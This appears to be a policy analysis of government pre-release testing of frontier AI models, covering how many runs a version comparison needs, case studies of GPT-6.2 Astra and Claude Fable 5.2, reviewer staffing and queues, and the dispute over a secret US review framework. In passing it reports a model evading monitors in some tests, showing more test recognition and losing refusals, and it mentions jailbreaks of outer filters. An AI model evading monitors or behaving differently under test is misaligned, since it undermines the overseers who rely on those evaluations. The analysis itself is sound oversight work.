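Comparing each update with the reference version solves most of the problem. With a 10% margin, the second update would need a full review because it would be 17% better than the reference, and it would then become the new reference. The six updates would lead to three full reviews. A 20% margin would lead to two, and a 30% margin to one, after the fourth update. Officials can therefore choose a margin based on how much unexamined progress they are willing to accept.

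Each full review also has to judge whether the model is dangerous in itself. If testers only confirmed that it was a little better than the previous reference model, changes would accumulate from one full review to the next, as they did with the hip implant, but with a larger change at each step.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A short review has to show that a new version is *not* much more capable, which takes far more evidence than showing that it can do something once. Suppose the reference version succeeds in half its runs, and testers want to rule out a rise of five percentage points or more. If the runs are independent, the number they need for each version is roughly:

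n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the success rate, 0.5, and *d* is the margin, 0.05. The expression p(1 − p) measures how much the result varies from run to run by chance, and the 2 is there because both versions vary. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve. The first gives a version that has really improved by five points at most a 5% chance of passing, and the second gives an unchanged version an 80% chance. The formula gives about 1,240 runs per version.

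The number of runs needed depends most on the margin. Ruling out a rise of ten points takes about 310 runs per version, while ruling out a rise of two points takes about 7,700. With ten runs per version, a common number for simulated networks, testers could rule out only a rise of 56 points or more. If a model already succeeds half the time, its success rate can't rise by more than 50 points, so ten runs can't rule out any possible increase.

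Pass-or-fail scores can be even less informative. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time. Chance may therefore explain why the results for one scenario alternated between pass and fail across four successive OpenAI models.

Testers can reduce the number of runs by giving both versions the same tasks. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better, so testers can replace 2p(1 − p) in the formula with the share of such tasks. If the versions' results differ on 20% of tasks, about 500 tasks are enough, with one attempt per version at each. If they differ on 10%, about 250 are enough. Similar versions tend to differ on fewer tasks, so this method saves the most work on minor updates.

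The tasks have to differ from one another, however. Running each of ten tasks 50 times would measure both versions' ability at those ten tasks quite precisely but reveal little about their ability at others. A government therefore needs hundreds of different private tasks, and creating them takes much more effort than rerunning a few.

Cost is less of an obstacle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest takeover of UK AISI's hardest simulated network took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. At that price and speed, 1,240 runs would cost $62,000 and take under three days with 100 running at once. Slower runs would cost more, but the total is still small compared with the sales a developer might lose during a month's delay.

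Running many tests at once also makes it harder for an unchanged version to pass. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all, so nearly every short review would turn into a full one. Testers could avoid this by choosing one main measure for each danger in advance. They could also run more attempts. Without paired tasks, they would need almost 2,700 runs per version on each test to give an unchanged version about an 80% chance of passing all ten.

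### GPT-6.2 Astra as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and SecureBio published an unusually detailed timetable of its review. SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, including the most important one, the loss of refusals. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the version with its outer filters off now refused every request in the screening test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, 18 days after receiving access.

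The versions with OpenAI's full safeguards had refused all these requests from the start, so the public would probably not have noticed the fault unless someone got past the outer filters. But SecureBio points out that people can jailbreak those filters and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted users, which would leave the model's own refusals as the main protection. A short review that tested only the finished product would have missed the problem.

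Biological ability changed little in the new version. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the 22% that experts scored. It did somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other knowledge tests. With all biological safeguards removed, it scored 69.8% at evading DNA screening, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor. Under the margins described above, these results probably would not have led to a full biological review, but the refusals would have led to one.

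A test can't show which of two versions is better if both reach the top score, as happened in UK AISI's cyber testing. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, but both Astra models did so in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off. The test clearly separates July's GPT-5.6 Sol from September's GPT-6 Astra, but it can't show whether November's GPT-6.2 Astra is better still. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. According to Thesis9, an error in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which makes it harder to compare the models' speed or cost.

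The institute published these results on December 1, two weeks after the model's release. It had also tested the model's alignment, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system card includes those findings. The card describes several changes for the worse, although the version number rose by only 0.2. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, was better at evading monitors in some tests, and was at first less resistant to jailbreaks. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

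By these standards, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a full review. A reviewer who looked only at its biology scores, or who followed a rule based on elapsed time, would have had reason to think it didn't.

### Claude Fable 5.2 as a test case

Outside testers examined Claude Fable 5.2 by testing Mythos 5.2, the same model with more permissive safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a capability report by METR and tests by UK AISI among the contents of Anthropic's system card. There is less public detail about how long the testers had. UK AISI had a pre-release version, which it did not have for Mythos 5.1.

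Unless UK AISI tested Mythos 5.1 after its launch, the most recent version it could compare with 5.2 was Mythos 5, from June. Comparing against an older version reveals accumulated change, but if the institute found a weakness in 5.2 that Mythos 5 lacked, it couldn't tell whether the weakness was new or had already been in 5.1, which had been in public use since September.

Whether a new version appears riskier can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Anthropic rated alignment risk, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions, "very low" for Fable 5. By November, according to Mowshowitz, the risk "remains 'low'" for Mythos 5.2. A comparison with Mythos 5.1 would show no change, but a comparison with Fable 5 shows that the rating rose one level in five months.

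The biology results are harder to interpret. Anthropic asked teams of experts to use Mythos 5.2 on difficult projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria, and had graders estimate how long the same work would take without it. Their estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. That 79% rise would pass any reasonable margin, but the figures are estimates, Opus 5.5 belongs to a different line of models, and no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached the next biological threshold, but doubted that judging a series of modest improvements this way would show in advance when a model would reach it.

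A government could resolve part of that doubt by running the same exercise with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, using new teams and graders who didn't know which model each team had used. Participants get only 16 hours with the model, so the exercise is much quicker than a full laboratory trial. If the gap turned out to be close to 79%, Fable 5.2 would need a full biological review, even though a model with a similar name had already had one.

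## How many reviews governments can run, and what waiting costs

A good rule for choosing which versions need a full review is of little use without people to do the reviews. Britain has far more reviewers than the United States, although most leading developers are American.

### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's funding at about $15 million, because CAISI could also draw on a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's annual allocation was about one-eighth of the British budget. Neither office spends all its money on testing, since UK AISI also does long-term research and CAISI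 also writes standards.

IFP's cost model budgets about $350,000 a year for each CAISI employee, plus overheads, contractors and computing. At those rates, CAISI could employ roughly 22 people on $10 million or 33 on $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the White House has assigned to it. Running tests and monitoring AI progress would take $13.7 million of that, more than Congress gave CAISI for all its work.

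The center has also had trouble keeping its leaders. ABC News reported that CAISI had no permanent director and that the head of its parent institute was filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the center. If CAISI has the 20 to 35 people its budget suggests, those three could be a tenth of its staff.

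Both parties want to give CAISI more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The administration then asked to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, Gates and Szakal told NIST's advisers in June (*NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, which houses CAISI, by about 14%.

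Later that month, a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Sexton also asks for at least $100 million. At IFP's rates, $20 million would pay for about 44 people and $100 million for about 220.

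CAISI shares American testing with other agencies. Executive Order 14409 has the NSA decide which models are covered, and other agencies lend specialists through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA is much larger than CAISI, but the number of its staff who work on model reviews isn't public, so outsiders can estimate only part of the country's review capacity.

### How long a review takes

The best public measure of CAISI's speed is its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on June 16. CAISI finished the assessment on July 8, 22 days after the release, and published the results on July 17, 31 days after the release (CAISI, 2026).

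Some of those 22 days went into preparation that a hosted model wouldn't need. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on rented servers and reproduced two of the developer's test results to check that it had set everything up correctly. A review of an American model might need less preparation and more time for attacking the safeguards. It is unclear how many people reviewed GLM-5.2, or what else they were working on.

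The joint test of Kimi K3 took a week, SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days, and UK AISI spent about three months on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. Thirty days is therefore a reasonable assumption for a full review in the calculations below, though it may be too short for biology.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it did them all after signing its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. If each took 22 days, it would usually have had more than one under way. But NIST didn't say what it counted as an evaluation, and some may have each been a single set of automated tests.

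### How many reviews the releases would require

The average number of reviews under way equals releases per day multiplied by the average number of days a review takes. Suppose developers release 40 models and updates a year. If each gets a 30-day review, testers will have 3.3 reviews under way on an average day (40 ÷ 365 × 30). If ten get 30 days and the other thirty get five days, the average falls to 1.2.

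Those figures are illustrative, but the real ones are similar. Anthropic and OpenAI released new or updated models on at least eleven dates between June 9 and November 17, or about one every 16 days. Before June, they had also released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring.

Perhaps five of the eleven deserved a full review: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table counts the other six as short reviews of seven days each. It also estimates the load from all five developers with CAISI agreements, assuming that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI together release half as often as Anthropic and OpenAI.

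| Releases | Days per review | Average number under way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration: 40 a year | 30 for all | 3.3 |
| Illustration: 40 a year | 30 for ten, 5 for thirty | 1.2 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, one every 16 days | 30 for all | 1.9 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, one every 16 days | 22 for all, as with GLM-5.2 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, one every 16 days | 30 for five in eleven, 7 for the rest | 1.1 |
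| Five developers, assumed half as many again | 30 for all | 2.8 |
| Five developers, assumed half as many again | 30 for five in eleven, 7 for the rest | 1.6 |

One team that handled one review at a time would fall behind on Anthropic and OpenAI alone, even if it gave most updates a short review. Reviewing models from all five developers would require at least two teams, or three if every update got a full review.

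Chinese models add to the workload. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out about a month apart over the summer. NIST lists an item on each among CAISI's publications, alongside an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April. If each review takes 22 days, one such model a month would occupy about three-quarters of a team's time. CAISI could perhaps staff two small teams on its present budget, but that would leave few people to write new tests. Two teams also could not handle both the work in the table's last row and a Chinese model every month.

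### Why a small shortage causes long waits

Two teams can handle an average of 1.6 reviews' worth of work, but not without delays, because models don't arrive at even intervals. For a single team and launches at random times, the average wait is roughly proportional to *u* ÷ (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the team is busy. The ratio is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A team that is nearly always busy has few free weeks to clear a backlog, so it carries each one into the next launch.

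If two teams reviewed only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, each model would wait an average of about five days for its review to begin. If the other three developers added 50% more releases, the average wait would be about 24 days, and a third team would cut it to less than three. If those developers released as often as Anthropic and OpenAI do, two teams would never catch up. These estimates use the mix of full and short reviews in the table, and the waits are long-run averages from a standard approximation.

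A government that wants quick reviews therefore has to pay for testers who sometimes have no model to test. They can use that time to write harder tests, which the government needs anyway, though the spending may look wasteful at a budget hearing.

Real launches may also cluster more than random ones, because rivals have a reason to respond quickly to each other's releases. Anthropic's 5.1 models went on sale on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. If testers had spent the 30 days before each release reviewing it, the two reviews would have overlapped for 28 days. On October 20, they would have had at least three reviews under way for the two companies: GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding a team wouldn't fully solve this if all three reviews needed the same virologist.

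The order of reviews also affects waiting times. A seven-day review that waits for a 30-day one to finish takes 37 days in total. Testers could let short reviews go first or reserve one team for them, although major models would then wait longer.

Long queues would also reduce testing time under OpenAI's proposed deadline, after which a developer could release a model even if CAISI hadn't finished testing it. If the deadline were 30 days from submission and the model spent 24 of them in the queue, testers would have six days left.

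### What a month of waiting costs

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 21% during a 30-day review (2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21). If a model first spent 24 days in a queue, the growth over the full 54 days would be about 41%.

These percentages overstate what users lose, because users still have the previous model while they wait. The delay also doesn't add up across releases. If every model arrives 30 days late, the public stays 30 days behind, as long as developers keep working on the next model during reviews and the queue for review doesn't grow.

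Waiting shortens the time during which a model is the newest its developer sells. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days and Fable 5.1 after 69, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75. If a 30-day hold had delayed one of these models but not its successor, it would have taken up 36% to 43% of that time.

The share of revenue lost would be smaller, since many customers would keep paying for the older model. A hold hurts the developer most when a rival is selling a similar model, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5 during the 19 days Fable 5 was offline. It costs the developer little if testing happens while the developer is still finishing its own checks, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra.

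Delay can also keep a model from people who would use it to protect computers. IFP reports that CISA, the agency responsible for defending American infrastructure, still didn't have access to Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic announced it, so its staff had to prepare for attacks by the model without being able to try it.

Defenders gain something from a delay if they know what to repair. A browser maker that learns of a flaw can send an update to most users within days, while a hospital may need months to replace the software in a scanner. Thirty days is enough for much of the repair work like the browser maker's, but only enough to start work like the hospital's. The public record doesn't show how much of this benefit the American government gets. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that CAISI was clearly running evaluations, but found no public evidence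 of how other agencies used the results to protect infrastructure or choose products.

The time a model spends waiting for review is much harder to justify than the review itself. Testers learn nothing about the model until they start, and a bank can't fix a flaw that nobody has found. Unless trusted partners already have the model, the wait holds up the developer and its customers with almost no benefit to defenders.

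### When open-weight models catch up

Holding back a hosted model can delay wider access to its level of hacking ability for only a limited time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking. CAISI's results agree with the lower figure, since GLM-5.2's hacking ability in June was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A thirty-day hold would last between a seventh and a quarter of the gap.

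For poorly defended organisations, an open model may be more dangerous than the older closed system it matches. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that the open models are much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easier to bypass.

It is unclear whether delaying a closed model's release would also slow open models. If open-model developers train partly on the closed model's answers, their models would be delayed too. If they progress independently, the delay would shorten the period in which the closed model's capabilities are available only through a hosted service with filters and account checks. Chinese developers may differ in this respect, so a delay could have both effects.

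The August framework excludes open models, so open-weight developers decide for themselves whether to wait. Z.ai chose to wait with GLM-5.3, publishing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The American government would have had no way to require this delay.

A longer review of the newest closed models wouldn't stop an attacker who had already downloaded an open one. It probably wouldn't stop someone who bought illicitly resold access to a hosted model either, because the reseller would get around the account checks after release.

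A short hold on releasing a closed model still makes sense when the model is well ahead of all others, because its hacking ability isn't yet available elsewhere and defenders can use the model before attackers get an open equivalent. The case for a hold is weak when several rivals already sell something similar or when an open-weight model is nearly as good.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest way for a developer to reduce launch delays is to give testers access earlier, so that the review takes place while its own staff are still working on the product. This can remove most of the delay, but it doesn't reduce the testers' workload. A 30-day review still occupies a team for 30 days, and someone still has to check the final version. Early access does help when several launches fall close together, because testers can begin whenever a team is free.

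Shared tests reduce the work each review takes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that independent testers and several other national institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. CAISI used Inspect to run ExploitBench and a science test on GLM-5.2. When two institutes use the same software, one can rerun the other's test without rebuilding it, and they can compare the scores with less guesswork.

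Outsiders can write tests as well. In October, the data company Scale published DualChem, its first benchmark through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is a set of tasks for judging chemical risks. A government with few chemists of its own could save a lot of time by using tests written by outsiders.

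But public tests can end up in a model's training data, which makes them less reliable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming tests. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Governments therefore need private tests that they share only with each other.

Governments will also have to keep replacing their tests. IFP expects a good set of tests can last many years before it needs major changes, so staff who write tests can later move to running them. That seems too optimistic for hacking tests, since UK AISI's 32-step network went from unbeaten to nearly too easy within months.

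Much of the testing is already automated. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, software tried 31 published methods of hijacking an agent and 30 published jailbreaks, generated further hijacking attacks, and used other AI models to mark many of the answers. More automation would shorten reviews, but people would still have to check the transcripts, and IFP notes that a model's reasoning can fill hundreds of pages. If governments added computers without adding people to read the transcripts, reviews would back up at that step.

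Computing also costs money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests* (2026) reports a warning from UK AISI that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". IFP's model sets aside about 8% for computing, which would be less than $700,000 in a $10 million budget. Ruling out a five-point improvement in one version of a model on one kind of task takes 1,240 runs. At $50 a run, the computing money would pay for about eleven such tests. Developers could supply the computing power, as Anthropic promised in June, as long as the testers decide how much they need.

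Outside assessors could take on whole reviews or parts of them. A specialist group can find an important fault quickly, as SecureBio did in its 18-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Firms in Britain, including Apollo Research and Faculty AI, do similar work, and the government has an £11 million fund to develop the industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set standards for these firms and that the national accreditation service certify them.

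Using private assessors would add capacity slowly. UK AISI would need a wider remit, and the experts who now test models would also have to write the standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching these experts. For the next year or two, private assessors would probably be most useful for short reviews and checks of a developer's procedures, while government staff kept the work that needs secret information.

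Britain and the United States could save more by dividing the work. UK AISI could test biological safeguards while CAISI tests models' hacking ability, and each could publish enough detail for the other to rely on its results. CAISI would benefit more because its budget is smaller.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. Britain regained access after 17 days. Running two 30-day reviews one after the other instead of at the same time would increase the total from 30 days to 60. The request also meant that UK AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, would have to wait for the United States, whose main testing office may have about 30 people.

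Staged release reduces the losses from waiting, though it doesn't make testing faster. A developer could give a model to hospitals, banks and software makers after a first week of tests, while the government completed its review. Those partners could start repairs, and the developer would earn some money from the model. Executive Order 14409 puts the government's 30 days before this stage, so overlapping the two periods would require officials to accept some early access before they had finished.

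Each organisation added to the list increases the risk that a partner's employee misuses the model or a thief gets in through a partner's account. But a short list leaves most clinics and town councils waiting for software makers to send them repairs. Officials could reduce both problems by giving first access to companies whose products are widely used, since a repair to a common operating system protects far more people than a repair to a bank's own website.

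## Whether the rules of review can stay secret

The framework that governs the American review is seven pages long, and the government has refused to release any of it. Secret rules can delay a model even when testers are available, because a developer can't schedule a review without knowing whether a new version needs one.

Officials can keep four things secret: the test questions, the threshold above which a model needs a review, the procedure, and the result for a particular model. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

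### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. If they leaked, a developer could train its model to refuse exactly those questions, which would make the model look safer than it is. Some questions about weapons would also reveal secret information. But publishing the questions would let outside specialists find badly written tasks and repeat the government's measurements. Testers could provide much of that benefit by publishing their hacking tests once they are too easy for current models.

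A published threshold can reveal what a government fears. If a model became subject to review once it could break into a certain industrial controller, a foreign spy agency would learn that American officials doubted they could defend that controller. A developer might also tune a model to score just under the threshold. These are good reasons to hide the exact test and score, but weaker reasons to hide the kinds of ability that trigger a review. Publishing those would tell developers early on whether to expect one. OpenAI publishes its own definition of Critical hacking ability, with no obvious benefit to attackers.

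There is little security reason to hide most of the procedure, which includes when the 30 days begin, who makes the decision and what a developer can do if it disagrees. An attacker would learn nothing useful from a rule about deadlines or appeals. Other parts could help a thief, such as a description of where the government keeps unreleased models and who can reach them. Officials may also want secrecy so that they can change their approach without explaining themselves.

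It is less clear whether governments should publish results. If a government reports that a model is unusually good at attacking a certain browser, criminals learn which model to try. Developers may also share less if they expect the government to publish their weaknesses, and CAISI's agreements promise them confidentiality. But hospitals and banks need to know what attackers will soon be able to do, and customers have few independent ways to check a developer's claims. British experience suggests that a government can publish scores safely. UK AISI regularly describes models' hacking abilities without publishing instructions for using those abilities, and developers have mostly kept giving it their models.

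### The dispute over publication

The American government began restricting the publication of results before it finished the framework. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Gizmodo article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

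On June 26, Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser to ask them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

Despite the pause, NIST released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. If officials intended this pattern, the public will be able to read about weaknesses only in models that never went through the American review.

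The White House then kept the framework private too. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August 4 briefing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House gave no reason for withholding the text. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* adds that officials had told companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework.

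On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help entrench them. The next day, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

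### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that Executive Order 14409 classifies only the benchmark, so the government can publish the rest. It also argues that the delay was doing harm because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing the federal rules, and investors and independent evaluators had to make decisions without them.

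Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September, and the two sides reached an agreement. But on October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the records are:

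- the seven-page framework, dated July 31
- a draft executive order on AI security from May 24, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption for national security applies only to properly classified information, yet a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. The official said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it, according to an Axios report quoted by Protect Democracy. Officials may have classified the document later, or parts of it may describe the benchmark. Even so, their claim that they can't separate out a single passage for release is a strong one,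 since people briefed on the framework had described its main terms to reporters in August.

A White House official denied in July that OpenAI needed permission to release GPT-5.6, but the government's description of the 28 messages indicates that officials were at least clearing customers for early access. They did so from the day before GPT-5.6's limited preview until two weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. The earliest messages predate the framework, so officials were making these choices before they had finished the rules.

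The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director. This matches accounts of GPT-5.6's limited preview. It also suggests that a water company that wasn't already a customer had little chance of being considered, however much it needed the help.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by November 6.

### How secret rules slow a release

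A developer that doesn't know the threshold can ask the government whether an updated model is covered, postpone the launch until it feels sure, or release the model and risk a directive like the one Anthropic received in June. Asking is the safest choice, but if every developer asked about every update, the NSA would have to rule on many that didn't need a full review. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA's answers.

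With a published rule, developers could plan much further ahead. For example, if a model needed a full review once it was 10% better than the reference version, a developer whose updates each improved by 8% would know that every second update needed one and could book it before finishing training. Testers could also see when several launches were approaching and start one review early.

Companies outside the August meeting know even less. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry these companies may not volunteer for review because they don't know enough about it. The government especially needs to hear from a new company with an unexpectedly capable model, so secrecy may leave a gap in the testing as well as slow it.

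When the rules are secret, outsiders also can't tell a careful clearance from a favour. If officials had kept a rival's model in review twice as long as GPT-5.6, the public wouldn't know whether the model was more dangerous or the White House liked the company less. Secrecy hurts honest officials too, because they can't prove they treated both companies alike.

Companies hoping to become trusted partners have the same problem. The law firm A&O Shearman, which Just Security cites, advised them to contact the relevant agencies "proactively" to improve their chances. That is sensible advice when there are no published criteria, but responding to these companies takes up officials' time.

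### What allied governments can't find out

By May, European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The framework didn't publicly settle whether they would get it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

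The question became urgent for Britain in September, when UK AISI lost early access to new models for 17 days at the White House's request. Without published terms, other governments can't tell whether that was an exception or standard practice. UK AISI also can't plan its testers' work well if a model may arrive two weeks late or not at all.

Secret American terms could also conflict with promises that developers have made elsewhere. Axios expected the framework to include nondisclosure rules. If those rules cover a model's existence or abilities, Google DeepMind might be unable to give Britain the priority access promised in their memorandum until the American review ends.

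The United States has some reason to keep secret which allies get early access to models. Publishing a list would show the others that Washington trusts them less, and a model with advanced hacking skills is also a tool for spying. But officials could tell each ally privately whether it will get access. That would let UK AISI plan its tests without revealing anything to the public.

### Ways to publish more

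Export controls offer one model for publishing the rules while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that these rules have for decades stated thresholds, such as encryption key length or chip performance, so that companies could work out their obligations. The government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capability, which officials would update as the technology changed.

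The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, while a developer can learn how well a model hacks only by testing it, and the score depends on the tester's effort. Computing power is easier to measure in advance, but De Mooy acknowledges that developers can get around a limit based on it. A public capability screen would probably work better. For instance, any model that solved half the tasks in a named public test would have to go to the NSA for a classified test. The screen would catch some harmless models, and officials would have to replace it every few months, but a developer would know the day it ran the public test whether its model needed the classified one.

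De Mooy also proposes publishing a maximum length for the review. When it ended, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited delay, and give written reasons. They could do all of this without revealing any test questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would instead keep the process classified but add outside checks. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do cybersecurity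 work for the government. They have secure sites, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The proposal would make errors more likely to come to light inside the government. It would do less to reassure the public, which would still have to trust an assessment it couldn't read. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would be checking an agency that belongs to their main sponsor. The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. The delay would be smallest if the centres spent most of their effort checking the benchmark between launches. If they had to examine every model before the NSA ruled on it, developers would have to wait in a second queue.

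The federation's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does for choosing trusted partners. The criteria might, for example, favour companies that maintain widely used operating systems or run power grids. Officials could publish them without naming any partner, which would keep customer lists confidential and avoid showing thieves where to look for an unreleased model. A rejected hospital group could then see which requirement it had not met.

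Governments could publish summaries of test results after a delay. A summary might cover which dangers the testers examined, how long they had, how the model compared with earlier ones and whether the developer fixed what they found. It would omit working attacks, and testers could hold it back until the developer had repaired its safeguards. The delay has to be fairly short for the summary to be useful to customers. Flagship models lasted less than three months in the second half of 2026, so a summary published six months after release would describe a model that most customers had already stopped using.

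De Mooy also suggests yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, plus prompt public notice of any restriction. If agencies failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. With so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which model a figure referred to, but that seems a minor drawback, since the release dates are already public.

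Courts can check whether a claim of secrecy is justified. The Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which a federal court in Washington examined similar claims by the intelligence agencies. The court asked whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. A judge who applied the same test to the framework might let the government withhold any description of the benchmark but order it to release the framework's deadlines and rules for choosing partners.

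But litigation is too slow to help with a particular release. The government took 84 days just to refuse Protect Democracy's request. A records lawsuit also can't settle whether officials treated a model fairly. To address fairness, De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to a different government authority.
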